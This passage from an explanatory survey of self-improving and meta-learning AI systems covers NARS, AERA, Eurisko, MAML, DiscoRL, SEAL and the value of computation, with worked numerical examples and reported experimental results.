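where k is a constant, usually 1. Frequency measures how often the statement has held, and confidence measures how much evidence there is. Suppose NARS flips a switch and a lamp comes on. It can infer that flipping the switch turns on the lamp, with a frequency of 1 but a confidence of at most 1/2, because it has seen this only once. If the lamp comes on in four out of five trials, the frequency is 0.8 and the confidence is 5/6, or about 0.83. Confidence can approach 1 but never reaches it, so new evidence can always change the belief.

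NARS can also use this belief in reverse. If its goal is light, flipping the switch becomes a candidate goal. If the switch is behind a closed door, another belief makes opening the door a candidate too. NARS can then combine "open the door" and "flip the switch" into a compound operation. In *Behavioral Self-Programming by Reasoning*, Wang calls this behavioural self-programming, because the system assembles its own course of action instead of following an algorithm written for the task. The source code stays the same. Wang accepts that a system could get new behaviour by editing its code, but thinks this is often not the most reliable, feasible or efficient way. Since NARS combines a constant set of basic actions, it would be at level one of Thórisson and colleagues' three levels.

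NARS usually doesn't have time to consider every belief that might matter, so it picks which ones to use partly by chance, favouring those that are simple, well supported, relevant to recent events and useful in the past. It also forgets low-priority items to free up space. Experience therefore changes which beliefs NARS uses as well as which it holds, but the rules of inference never change. As a result, NARS may give different answers to the same question on different days, and Wang acknowledges that it is less predictable than ordinary software.

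Wang (2021), in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*, contrasts this design with Soar, which solves routine problems with its rules and learns by chunking. In NARS, reasoning and learning are the same process, so the system learns when it infers a general belief from one flip of a switch. That belief goes beyond what NARS already knew, which chunking does not allow. Because the belief may be false, NARS has to keep track of evidence, which Soar's chunks do not require.

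The case for NARS depends more on the justification of its rules than on demonstrations like Rosie's. In 2018 Wang and colleagues described it as mostly implemented but still being tested and tuned. They had also given it preliminary operations for monitoring and adjusting its own reasoning, which would take it further towards learning to think better.

### AERA watches two people talk

AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, is built on Wang's assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources, but for the more practical purpose of controlling machinery such as robots and power grids. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) start it with a small "seed" of code containing some top-level goals, called drives, and a few initial models of the world. The system is then supposed to write most of its own programs.

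These programs are very small. Each model links two patterns, such as "I send the command to move my hand" and "my hand is somewhere else". When the first pattern occurs, the model predicts the second. When the second is a goal, the model proposes the first as a way to reach it. A skill consists of many models working together, and a deployed system may have thousands of models. A fixed component called the executive runs and schedules them, and contains the algorithms for building new ones.

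AERA learns when something surprises it, either because a prediction fails or because it reaches a goal unexpectedly. It looks back through recent events for anything that might explain the surprise, on the assumption that causes come before effects. It then turns each candidate into a new model and tries it out. Most of the candidates will be wrong, so the executive keeps score:

reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

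A model that has been right in its only test scores 0.5. One that has been right 9 times out of 10 scores 0.82, and one that has been right 90 times out of 100 scores 0.89, because it has been tested more. The score equals the product of the two numbers that NARS gives a belief, if k is 1. When a model's reliability falls too low, the executive stops acting on its predictions but continues to check them. If its reliability falls further, the executive deletes the model.

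The same process narrows models that are too general. In an example from Nivel and colleagues, a system's model predicts that any bus goes to Reykjavik University. The system then observes two yellow number 19 buses get there and a yellow 14 and a yellow 15 go elsewhere. The two number 19s have different licence plates, so the system builds a condition that ignores the plate and requires a yellow number 19.

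Conditions like this are models of when other models work. AERA can build them because its executive records each use of a model and feeds the record back as input, like data from a camera. In this limited sense, the system models itself as well as the world. It also spends more effort learning about things where its success rate has changed unexpectedly. AERA's designers wrote the formula that directs this effort, whereas the algebra program found its own rule for choosing exercises.

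Nivel and colleagues use "bounded" to mean that the system has a mission to fulfil, finite computing resources, and parts that it may never rewrite. In particular, they don't let it change how it manages its motivations, because a system that could do so might escape the constraints its designers had imposed. They describe AERA as rewriting itself, since its models are executable code. But the executive stays fixed, so by the definition used here AERA improves without changing its architecture.

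They tested a prototype called S1 by having it watch two people talk and then take over from one of them. The two people sat in separate places and saw each other as animated figures across a virtual table. In the first experiment, one told the other to pick up coloured blocks and spheres and put them down elsewhere. S1 watched for about two and a half minutes, or 17 turns, and could then play either part.

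In the main experiment, an interviewer asked what six objects, including a glass bottle and a newspaper, were made of and how to recycle them. The speakers had a vocabulary of 100 words, and S1 started with no grammar. Its seed gave it basic movements, some categories of sensory data, and rewards such as getting the interviewee to speak when S1 was the interviewer. After watching interviews for about 20 hours, or some 8,000 turns, it could take either role. It put words in the right order, answered the questions appropriately, looked and pointed at the right objects, and took turns without long silences.

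S1 also handled a situation it had not seen. It had watched an interviewer interrupt when time was running out near the end of an interview. When S1 was the interviewer, the human deliberately gave overlong answers to the first questions. S1 predicted that it would miss the deadline, so it interrupted. This is better evidence of learning than the interviews that went smoothly, because a system that only replayed what it had seen would have waited until near the end to interrupt.

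The team reported zero errors in both experiments, but they had S1 keep watching until it could predict all the main types of event before they tested it. The two people it learned from were developers of the system, and one of them was also its partner in the main test. Members of the team judged its behaviour from videos. They also ran a statistical analysis that looks for sequences of events that recur with similar timing. It found much the same pattern of questions and answers with S1 as between the two humans, though the humans' patterns were somewhat more complex. This supports the claim about turn-taking, but the analysis cannot tell whether an answer was correct, so the error count depends on the team's judgement of the videos.

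Even if the zero is right, the experiment shows that S1 learned a complicated task, not that it got better at learning. Nobody measured whether it learned more in its second ten hours than in its first. Comparing the two and a half minutes with the 20 hours doesn't show improvement either, because the second task was so much harder. AERA also had functions that used its self-models to control its workload, but the team did not use them in S1. The title's "recursive self-improvement" fairly describes what the team designed AERA to do, but the interviews hardly test it.

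Nivel and colleagues also acknowledge that AERA had trouble with hidden causes because it learned only from surprises, and that it lacked the curiosity to run its own experiments.

### Eurisko rewrites its rules of thumb

Before starting Cyc, Doug Lenat worked on programs that make discoveries. The first, AM (1976), explored elementary mathematics. It used a large collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, to find things to investigate and to evaluate whether the results were interesting. It made new concepts by altering the code of old ones. For example, requiring both inputs of multiplication to be the same produces squaring, a useful concept.

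AM's early discoveries attracted attention, but it eventually stopped making new ones. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, traced this limit to its heuristics. AM could reach new areas of mathematics but could not come up with powerful new heuristics suited to them, so it had to keep exploring with rules its author had written for other areas.

The obvious remedy was to have AM explore heuristics as another subject, but this proved harder than Lenat expected. *EURISKO* explains that AM had been lucky to be written in LISP. Because LISP is closely related to mathematics, a small change to the code for a mathematical concept often produced another sensible concept. LISP has no such relationship with heuristics, and the same kinds of change to a good heuristic almost always produced something useless, and often worse than useless.

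Lenat therefore designed a new language for Eurisko, which he had conceived in 1976. The language split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. One heuristic, for instance, was to divide a task list into about three parts if it was more than four times as long as the average list. If the program changes "four" to "ten", or "three" to "two", the rule still makes sense. Random changes to a single block of code would have been more likely to break it.

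Lenat reported results in eight areas, including number theory, the design of three-dimensional computer chips, and the discovery of new heuristics and new kinds of slot. The best known is Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design fleets of warships within a budget. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, the program designed ships, simulated battles, analysed the results, adjusted the fleets and fought again. One finding was that armour could easily protect a ship from energy guns. Lenat entered a fleet he had developed with Eurisko in a tournament and won. Most other entrants had about 20 lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous weapon.

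It is hard to say how much of the victory belonged to Eurisko. After every 12 hours or so of running time, Lenat went through its output, removed heuristics he thought were invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. A commenter on *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS Win* suspects that much of the advantage came from having a computer do the bookkeeping, which lets a player try far more battles, and from Lenat's taking the competition more seriously than people who had come to role-play. This is a guess, but nobody ran a comparison that could refute it, such as a simulator with the heuristics held fixed.

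The computer scientist Tom Dietterich made a similar complaint about AM, calling it a methodological failure because nobody did the follow-up studies needed to find out why it succeeded and failed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, is kinder, and points out that most AI projects get no follow-up at all, whereas Lenat went back and tried to explain what had gone wrong. Lenat's explanation is plausible, and he built a new program based on it, but that doesn't isolate the cause as an experiment would.

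Eurisko could also make a much deeper kind of change, rewriting its own control structure, the loops that choose a topic, then a task, then a heuristic. Lenat made this possible by storing the control structure in the same form as the program's other concepts. In the terms of the algebra program, this is depth 4. Lenat reported that these rewrites "always resulted in bugs", and blamed an inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning. The explicit control structure was useful for other things, such as explaining what the program was doing and noticing when it might be stuck in a loop.

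Eurisko was allowed to modify itself but lacked the ability. Its changes to heuristics were more successful, but they depended on a language that Lenat had designed so that small changes would make sense. The program discovered some new slots itself, so it did not depend entirely on his choices. But AM's difficulty seems likely to return whenever a program moves into a subject that its language doesn't suit, and Eurisko had no general way of designing a better language.

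### Four places to draw the line

| System | Fixed | Changed by the system | What decides whether a change stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soar | Memories, decision procedure, chunking | Rules, facts, remembered events, numerical preferences | A chunk goes in without a test; reward adjusts the numerical preferences |
| NARS | Inference rules, evidence formulas, basic control routine | Beliefs, derived goals, compound actions | Accumulated evidence and usefulness |
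| AERA | Executive, management of drives | Models, conditions on models, subgoals | Whether predictions come true |
| Eurisko | Underlying language and, in practice, the control loops | Concepts, heuristics, some slots | Its own heuristics and Lenat's judgement |

The designers had different reasons for the limits they set. Soar's fixed parts are a scientific hypothesis about what all human thinking has in common, so an agent that rewrote them would no longer be testing that hypothesis. Wang fixed the logic so that each step of reasoning would have its own justification, however the system combined the steps. Nivel and colleagues wanted to keep control of the machine's goals. Lenat would have allowed more change than any of the others if his program had been capable of it.

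They also disagreed about goals. AERA's designers prevented it from changing its motivations, while NARS gets only its initial goals from people and then derives others, which can compete with the originals for attention. Wang says that no fixed measure of utility guides NARS. Designers of two systems with fixed architectures can therefore have very different levels of assurance about what their systems will pursue.

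Nivel and colleagues criticise Soar for not reasoning about its own operation, and say it is unclear how a Soar system could improve over time in any goal-directed way. The first criticism is partly right, since Laird himself gives Soar only a "partial" for reasoning about its own reasoning. The second goes too far, because the robot in the hall learned a better way of choosing doors as a result of having a goal and getting stuck.

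None of the four became the basis of mainstream AI. Lenat left discovery programs for Cyc. NARS continued as the open-source project OpenNARS. Soar is still in use and influences new designs. *Nested Episodic State Topology (NEST)* (2026), a theoretical proposal for representing states of mind as graphs, treats Soar's impasses and chunking as special cases of its own scheme.

*CogRec* (2025) describes a product recommender that combines Soar with a language model. The Soar agent handles what it can with its own rules. When it reaches an impasse, it queries the language model, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule that Soar keeps after the conversation ends. The language model supplies the broad knowledge that Laird found missing. But chunking still doesn't test whether the answer is good, so the agent may keep following a bad one without querying the model again.

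## How does a system learn to learn?

AERA's designers did not check whether it got better at learning as it went along. In meta-learning, developers measure how well a system learns by giving it many tasks and scoring it on each after a little practice. They then use the scores to change how it practises.

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses animal photographs as an example. Ten labelled photographs of each species are too few to train an ordinary classifier to tell cats from horses. But cats differ from horses in the same sorts of ways as they differ from dogs, such as nose shape and body outline. A system that has practised on many other pairs of animals could therefore need only a handful of pictures to learn to distinguish a new pair.

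Each pair of animals is one task. The inner loop practises on some of the photographs for that pair, and a test on the others gives a loss, a number that is higher when the system makes more or worse errors. The outer loop adjusts whatever the designers have left open to it, written here as ω, to make this loss small on average:

inner loop: θᵢ = Learn(ω, practice data for task i)

outer loop: choose ω to minimise the average of Lossᵢ(θᵢ, test data for task i)

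Here θᵢ is what the system learns on task i, such as the weights of its network. The average is over the task distribution, meaning the range of tasks the developers draw from and how often each comes up. Developers also hold back some whole tasks, such as species that never appeared in training, for a final exam. During the exam ω stays fixed, and the system practises on each new task before taking that task's test.

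Meta-learning lets a system learn new tasks quickly, but *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) points out that it needs much more training data than ordinary learning, because it trains a whole learning method and not just one skill. The method may also fit its training tasks so closely that it works less well on others. The extra training makes sense for a system that will have to adapt often, since the developers run the outer loop only once.

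Researchers proposed learning to learn before computers were powerful enough for it. Ren and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1987, which used evolution to improve both solutions and the procedures that produced them. In 1991 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues added adjustable parameters to the rule that changes a network's connections, so that a computer could tune the rule. Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt's 1998 collection *Learning to Learn* offered a simple test: a system learns to learn if its performance on each task improves with the number of tasks it has seen. Most of the research on meta-learning for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, came after 2016.

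### A better starting point

A neural network normally starts training from random weights. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, instead used the outer loop to find starting weights from which a few steps of ordinary gradient descent go a long way. Their method, MAML, repeats two updates:

inner loop, for each task i: θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

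outer loop: θ ← θ − β∇ΣLᵢ(θᵢ′)

Lᵢ is the loss on task i, ∇ is its slope with respect to the starting weights θ, and α and β are step sizes. The outer loop changes θ to reduce the loss at θᵢ′, the weights after the inner loop has taken its step.

A network with a single weight, t, shows what difference this makes. Suppose it has to learn two tasks, with losses t² and 0.25(t − 4)². The first loss is lowest at t = 0, and the second at t = 4. The inner loop takes one step of size 0.5.

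On the first task the slope is 2t, so the step goes from t to t − 0.5 × 2t = 0. One step solves this task from any starting point. The second task has a much gentler slope, 0.5(t − 4), so the step goes from t to 0.75t + 1, which covers only a quarter of the distance to 4.

Joint training, which minimises the total loss without thinking about practice, picks t = 0.8 as the best compromise. MAML picks t = 4.

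| Starting point | Total loss before practice | Total loss after one step on each task |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0.8 (joint training) | 3.2 | 1.44 |
| t = 4 (MAML) | 16 | 0 |

MAML's starting point is five times worse before practice because it performs very badly on the first task. That task is easy to learn, so the inner loop can learn it without preparation. MAML therefore starts at the solution to the other task, which is slow to learn.

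The outer loop finds this point by calculating how changing the starting point would change the loss after the inner step. From t = 0.8, the inner step on the second task reaches 1.6, where the slope of the loss is −1.2. Raising the starting point by one unit would raise the adapted value by 0.75, so the outer loop gets a slope of 0.75 × −1.2 = −0.9 and moves t upwards. The first task contributes nothing, since its inner step lands on 0 from any starting point. In a large network, calculating the equivalent of that 0.75 takes an extra pass of computation, and Finn and colleagues also tried a version that leaves it out to save computation.

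MAML's advantage is speed. After ten inner steps instead of one, the joint starting point would also have a total loss below 0.01. The advantage also depends on the learning rule. With an inner step size of 2 instead of 0.5, one step would solve the second task from any starting point and overshoot on the first, and the best starting point would be 0. A starting point is therefore good only for a particular way of learning, which MAML takes as given.

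Finn and colleagues reported the best results at the time on two tests of learning to classify images from a few examples, and faster learning in reinforcement learning. Ordinary transfer learning, in which engineers train a network on one task and then fine-tune it on another, is closely related to meta-learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as meta-learning with one base task. In transfer learning, however, nobody chooses the first network for how well it will fine-tune.

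### Learning while the weights stay fixed

Beck and colleagues imagine a robot chef that has to work in a stranger's kitchen. The pots may be in any cupboard, and the robot can't spend months finding them by trial and error. If it has trained in many different kitchens, it may have learned to look in the likely places first and to remember what it finds. It can then learn its way around the new kitchen without changing its weights, as long as it has somewhere to keep track of what it has found.

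A recurrent network, whose activity at one moment feeds into the next, can learn through that activity. The network receives its last action and the resulting reward along with what it sees, so its activity can come to reflect what has worked in the current task. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), following work from 2016, describes two loops in such a system. The outer loop slowly trains the weights by reinforcement learning over many tasks. This produces an inner loop, which runs in the network's activity and can keep learning after the weights are frozen. The inner loop may also learn very differently from the outer loop, for example in a few tries instead of millions.

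The outer loop favours agents that explore and take risks in their first few attempts at a task if those attempts carry no penalty, but it favours more careful agents if every attempt counts.

Language models do something similar when they pick up a task from examples in their input. This in-context learning became well known with GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3's developers trained it to predict text, without a separate outer loop for in-context learning. Text contains many patterns that a reader can pick up partway through, so a model predicts it better if it learns from context. Hoppmann and Scholz warn that it is hard to tell how much of such abilities is real meta-learning without precise measures.

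It may seem odd that a network can learn with fixed weights. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, worked out one way it can happen in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They used temporal-difference learning, a standard method for estimating how much future reward to expect from each situation. It compares an old estimate with what happened next and corrects the estimate by part of the difference. In their construction, each layer of the network carries out one round of corrections:

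new v(s) = v(s) + Σ K(sₖ, s) × [rₖ + γv(sₖ′) − v(sₖ)]

Here v(s) is the estimated value of situation s. The sum runs over the past events in the input. In event k, the agent went from situation sₖ to sₖ′ and received reward rₖ. The square brackets contain the surprise, γ discounts later rewards, and K gives more weight to past situations that resemble s. A network with 15 layers therefore makes 15 rounds of corrections before it gives its answer.

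Across 300 randomly generated tasks, the network's average error fell as the history in its input grew longer, though its weights stayed the same. Xie and colleagues also proved that these weights are among the best possible for a certain training objective, so training could plausibly find them. The researchers set the weights by hand, and the result covers only judging a fixed way of behaving. It proves that this kind of learning can happen inside a transformer, but not that commercial language models learn this way.

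### Training language models to use their failures

Language models are much better at learning from examples they are given than from their own trial and error. One likely reason is that ordinary reinforcement learning treats each attempt at a task as a separate event, so the model gets no reward for discovering something that would help it next time.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changed the reward. Its method, LaMer, gives a model up to three attempts at a problem. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, which is added to its input for the next attempt. Success on a later attempt also earns credit for the earlier ones, multiplied by 0.6 for each step back. A move on the first attempt that leads to success on the third earns 36% of the reward.

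On the puzzle game Minesweeper, LaMer solved 44.1% of boards on the first attempt, compared with 52.0% for the best model trained in the ordinary way. Given three attempts, it solved 74.4%, compared with 55.1%. On a shopping task, LaMer also started behind and finished ahead. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it was slightly ahead from the start and finished with 55.9% against 44.1%.

Part of this lead may have nothing to do with learning, because LaMer's attempts were more varied. A player who tries three different things will succeed more often than one who tries the same thing three times, even if they ignore the results. But what was in LaMer's memory clearly mattered too. In Sokoban, agents that could see only their written reflections solved 56.4% of puzzles within three attempts, while those that could see only a record of their earlier moves solved 34.8%.

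Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, avoided this difficulty by measuring success only on the third attempt. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and blackjack, and rewarded it for the number of successes in three attempts. They tested it on two games it had not trained on, finding a way through an unknown maze and Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden code.

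| Success rate on the third attempt | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 22% | 27% |
| After training on single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| After training across three attempts | 55% | 59% |

A larger version, with 14 billion parameters, matched the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, on the two games. Mastermind resembles Wordle, which the model had already played, because both involve guessing a hidden sequence from clues about earlier guesses. The maze has less in common with the training games, and the lead over ordinary training was smaller there, at 10 percentage points compared with 38 on Mastermind. The method does help with new games, but how much seems to depend on how closely they resemble the old ones.

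Lin and colleagues stopped at three attempts because the record of a longer series would not have fit into the model's input. Their outer loop trains a model to learn quickly but not to keep what it learns.

### Discovering the learning rule

In both approaches so far, researchers write the rule that the outer loop uses to adjust weights. They have found many such rules for reinforcement learning over decades of trial and error. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a rule that a computer found from experience, using only toy problems. Agents that used this rule still made respectable progress at Atari video games.

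Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, did the same on a much larger scale and published the result in *Nature*. The rule, DiscoRL, is itself a neural network, which they call the meta-network. It develops as follows:

1. A large population of agents plays different games. Each agent chooses actions and also makes predictions, some of which have no assigned meaning.
2. The meta-network takes in a stretch of each agent's play, including its predictions and rewards, and outputs targets for its choices and predictions.
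3. The agents adjust their weights towards these targets. This is the inner loop.
4. The outer loop measures how well the agents now play, calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have helped them play better, and makes that change.

At first the meta-network is random, so its outputs are useless. Over many rounds it becomes an effective learning rule, and the agents' predictions acquire meanings. Some, for example, came to anticipate large rewards or how undecided the agent would be about its next actions, though nobody had specified either as a target.

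The result was a rule called Disco57, after the 57 Atari games the researchers used. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, a summary of the *Nature* paper, gives its Atari score as 13.86, higher than that of any published rule designed by people. On the usual scale for these games, random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. The score averages the middle half of the results, so a few extraordinary games cannot account for it.

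The meta-network had developed on the same 57 games, so this score is not evidence of transfer. Games that were not used in its development provide better evidence. New agents trained with Disco57 beat the published results on ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. They also reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. These games look very different from Atari games and have different controls, so a rule that merely encoded how to win at Atari would have been no use in them.

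The approach takes a lot of computation. Discovering Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 of Google's specialised processor cores. This is not extreme for the field, since finding the best rule took about as much play as three full experiments on each Atari game, and researchers who design rules by hand also run many experiments.

In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several other ways to run the outer loop, including evolution and asking a language model to propose code for the rule. They suggested that many systems could benefit from having a language model in the loop.

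### Updating the weights after release

Hassabis wanted models to keep changing during use. The obvious way is to let a model update its own weights whenever it encounters something worth keeping.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that trains a language model to write its own study notes. The model reads a passage and writes out some of what the passage implies. An inner loop fine-tunes the model's weights on these notes, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. If its answers have improved, an outer loop trains it to write more notes of that kind.

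This raised the share of correct answers from 33.5% to 47.0%. SEAL's notes also worked better than notes by GPT-4.1, a stronger model, perhaps because SEAL had learned which notes helped it in particular.

In a second experiment, SEAL had to solve visual puzzles from a few examples. It chose how to vary the examples and set parts of its own learning procedure, such as the step size and the number of passes through the data. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before the outer loop had trained the model, though a configuration designed by people did better still. The test had only eight puzzles, with five tries at each, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

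Forgetting is the main obstacle. Changing a network's weights to store something new may spoil what they already store. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* by teaching a small model twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. In one version, the model trained on each fact as the same statement in two formats, and in the other, as 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

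After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen if it had trained on repeated statements and 46% if it had trained on varied examples. The researchers then chose the training method for an early fact and for ten later ones separately. The model kept 44% to 48% if the later facts came with varied examples, but only 8% to 9% if they came as repeated statements. How it had learned the early fact made no clear difference, so the later training caused the forgetting.

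O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts about which the repeated-statement model failed every question. The model still assigned the original sentences a much higher probability than before it had learned the facts, with about 69% of the initial increase typically remaining. So some of the forgetting is a failure to use information that is still there, which may be easier to fix than erasure.

Even 46% is poor for twenty short facts. With the fact in its input, the same model got 91%, though the marking was more lenient. For now, a model uses a fact far more reliably when a note in its context states it than when the fact is written into its weights, as long as someone supplies the right note.

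SEAL has the same weakness. *STABLE* (2025) notes that SEAL's successive edits can overwrite earlier learning because nothing checks for this. The outer loop's reward depends only on questions about the new passage, so it does not measure what the model still remembers. *STABLE* adds a test that each edit must pass before the system accepts it, much like the algebra team's two hundred exercises. Ren and colleagues mention another approach, in which self-referential networks learn how to learn with less forgetting.

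Updating a model's weights also invalidates the benchmark results, security reviews and integration tests that a company has accumulated for that exact version. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that losing this certification costs more than the computing needed for an update, and proposes confining updates so that the released file never changes.

### Who runs the outer loop?

| Method | What the outer loop adjusts | What the inner loop changes | What stays fixed |
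|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | Starting weights | Weights | Gradient descent, layout of the network |
| Recurrent networks, LaMer and Lin and colleagues' method | Weights | Activity, or text in the input | Layout of the network, size of its memory, and the weights once training ends |
| DiscoRL | The meta-network | The agents' weights | Layout of the agents, general form of their updates, procedure for improving the meta-network |
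| SEAL | How the model writes its notes | Weights | Fine-tuning method, apart from some settings; source of the reward |

The algebra program ran its own outer loop and kept adjusting its choice of exercises. In the methods above, developers usually run the outer loop before release and then switch it off. The robot chef would still learn its way around each new kitchen, but it would learn its hundredth no faster than its second, because it would no longer be getting better at learning.

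Developers could leave the outer loop running, but it needs a supply of tasks and a score for each one. SEAL's training relied on passages that came with questions and answers, which office documents lack. Meta-learning still takes a great deal of human work, which Beck and colleagues describe as moving from designing the learning algorithm to designing the training tasks and deciding which parts of the algorithm can be learned.

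DiscoRL is hard to classify under the definition of architecture used here, because the definition includes the learning rule and DiscoRL changes that rule. An agent that trains with Disco57 receives the rule from outside and cannot alter it, so the rule is part of the agent's architecture. The larger system of agents, meta-network and training program does alter the rule, but only because its designers made the rule changeable. The larger system's architecture is the procedure that improves the meta-network, and that procedure stays the same throughout. Both the agent and the larger system therefore work within a fixed architecture, even though DiscoRL changes a learning rule that most other systems keep fixed.

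### Tasks unlike the training tasks

All of these methods assume that new tasks will resemble old ones. The network with one weight shows what can happen if they don't. Suppose a third task has loss 0.25(t + 4)², which is lowest at t = −4. After one inner step from MAML's starting point of 4, the loss is 9. After one step from the compromise at 0.8, it is only 3.24. Because MAML's starting point was tuned for learning the two training tasks, it leads to a higher loss after one step on this task than a starting point chosen without regard to further learning.

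Real measurements are harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues trained LaMer on four types of household chore in a text-based simulation, then tested it on those and two new types. Its success rates on the familiar types ranged from 89.5% to 100%. On the new types, they were 81.0% for cooling an object and putting it away, and 50.2% for putting away two objects.

| Average success rate | Four familiar types | Two new types |
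|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 59.5% | 32.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 83.3% | 47.1% |
| LaMer | 94.4% | 65.6% |

LaMer's score fell from 94.4% on familiar types of chore to 65.6% on new ones. The untrained model's score fell almost as much, so the new types were probably just harder. LaMer beat the untrained model by about 35 percentage points on familiar chores and 34 on new ones, so nearly all the benefit carried over. The benefit of ordinary training shrank from about 24 points to 15. However, cooling an object, one of the new chores, is not very different from heating one, which was a familiar chore.

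The signs of trouble are clearer in Minesweeper. LaMer led ordinary training by 19 points on boards like those it had trained on, but by only 5 on boards with the most mines the researchers tried. Its lead held up better in Sokoban, falling from 12 points to 10 with more boxes.

A discovered learning rule can also run into conditions that its training never included. DeepMind developed Disco103, the successor to Disco57, on 103 games in which an agent learned alone. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used it to train pairs of agents that had to cooperate, so each agent's partner was changing at the same time. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.066. To separate the two agents' contributions, the researchers paired the trained agent with the original, untrained version of its partner. The score was 0.119 lower than when both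 agents were untrained. By this measure, at least, the agent trained with Disco103 had got slightly worse, and its partner's improvement had hidden the decline.

With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook a standard rule designed by people. It also did better in a cooking game where agents share a cramped kitchen. Agents trained with the human-designed rule scored 18.49 with their usual partners but 2.99 with strangers, because they had settled into rigid habits and kept getting in each other's way. Disco103's agents scored 9.96 with strangers. Luo and Li found that Disco103 transferred unevenly to shared tasks, and that a rising team score was not enough to tell when it had worked.

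The standard remedy is to train on a wider range of tasks. Disco103 was developed on nearly twice as many games as Disco57, using nearly twice as much computing time. It did about as well on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. These included Crafter, a survival game that neither rule was developed on, where Disco103 reached human-level performance. DiscoRL therefore passes Thrun and Pratt's test, applied here to a learning rule.

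But people have to make the games, so the supply is limited. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) instead tried to develop a rule on sixteen artificial worlds made from randomly generated neural networks. It is still unclear whether longer training in such worlds would produce a competitive rule.

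## How does a system learn to think better?

Meta-learning helps a system pick up new tasks. A system can also improve at problems it already knows enough to solve, by choosing better what to think about and when to stop. The algebra program did this when it learned to stop working on an expression that had doubled in length. How good such a rule is depends on how valuable further thinking would have been.

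### What is a thought worth?

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the standard answer in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They treated a computation as an action with a benefit and a cost:

value of a computation = expected value of the best choice after it − expected value of the best choice now − cost of the computation

Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14. B is worth 9 on average, so a system that has to choose now should take A. If it thinks first, it will find out what B is worth. It will then take B if B is worth 14 and A otherwise, which gets it 14 half the time and 10 the other half, or 12 on average. That is 2 more than it would get by choosing now, so thinking first is worthwhile if it uses resources worth less than 2.

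Thinking helps only when it changes the system's choice. If B were worth either 4 or 9, thinking would still reveal B's value, but the effort would be wasted because the system would choose A either way.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to the 1960s. Its proposers included I. J. Good, who is also known for the concept of an intelligence explosion. Good wanted to use the idea to control a chess program's search. Russell and Wefald extended it to sequences of computations and tried it on the board game Othello.

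The problem is much harder when useful thinking takes several steps. Suppose it takes two steps to work out what B is worth, each step reduces the payoff by 0.5, and the first reveals nothing useful. A system that values one step at a time sees a loss of 0.5 and no benefit, so it stops. A system that looks further ahead loses 1 and gains 2. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule favours more thinking, so does the best possible policy, which means the rule's only possible stopping error is to stop too early.

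They also proved that the best policy uses, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. In the example with A and B, perfect information is worth 2, so if each computation costs 0.1, the best policy averages at most 20 computations.

However, there may be no limit to how much a system thinks on a single occasion. If it runs simulations to compare two options, the results can keep cancelling out and leave it as undecided as it was at the start. If another simulation was worth running then, it is still worth running now, because the effort already made is irrelevant. An ideal thinker will therefore sometimes put more effort into a decision than the decision is worth.

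Estimating the value of a thought itself requires computation, and finding the best sequence of thoughts usually takes far more computation than it saves. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the theory's founders eventually abandoned the approach because it required too much computation.

### Learning which thoughts to have

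A system may be able to learn to estimate the value of a thought instead of calculating it. The method in *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) combines two estimates that are fairly easy to work out: the benefit of deciding after just one more computation, which is usually too low, and the benefit of knowing everything, which is too high. It takes a weighted mixture of the two and subtracts a weighted penalty for computing. It then adjusts the weights by trial and error to get the most reward after deducting the penalty for the thinking done.

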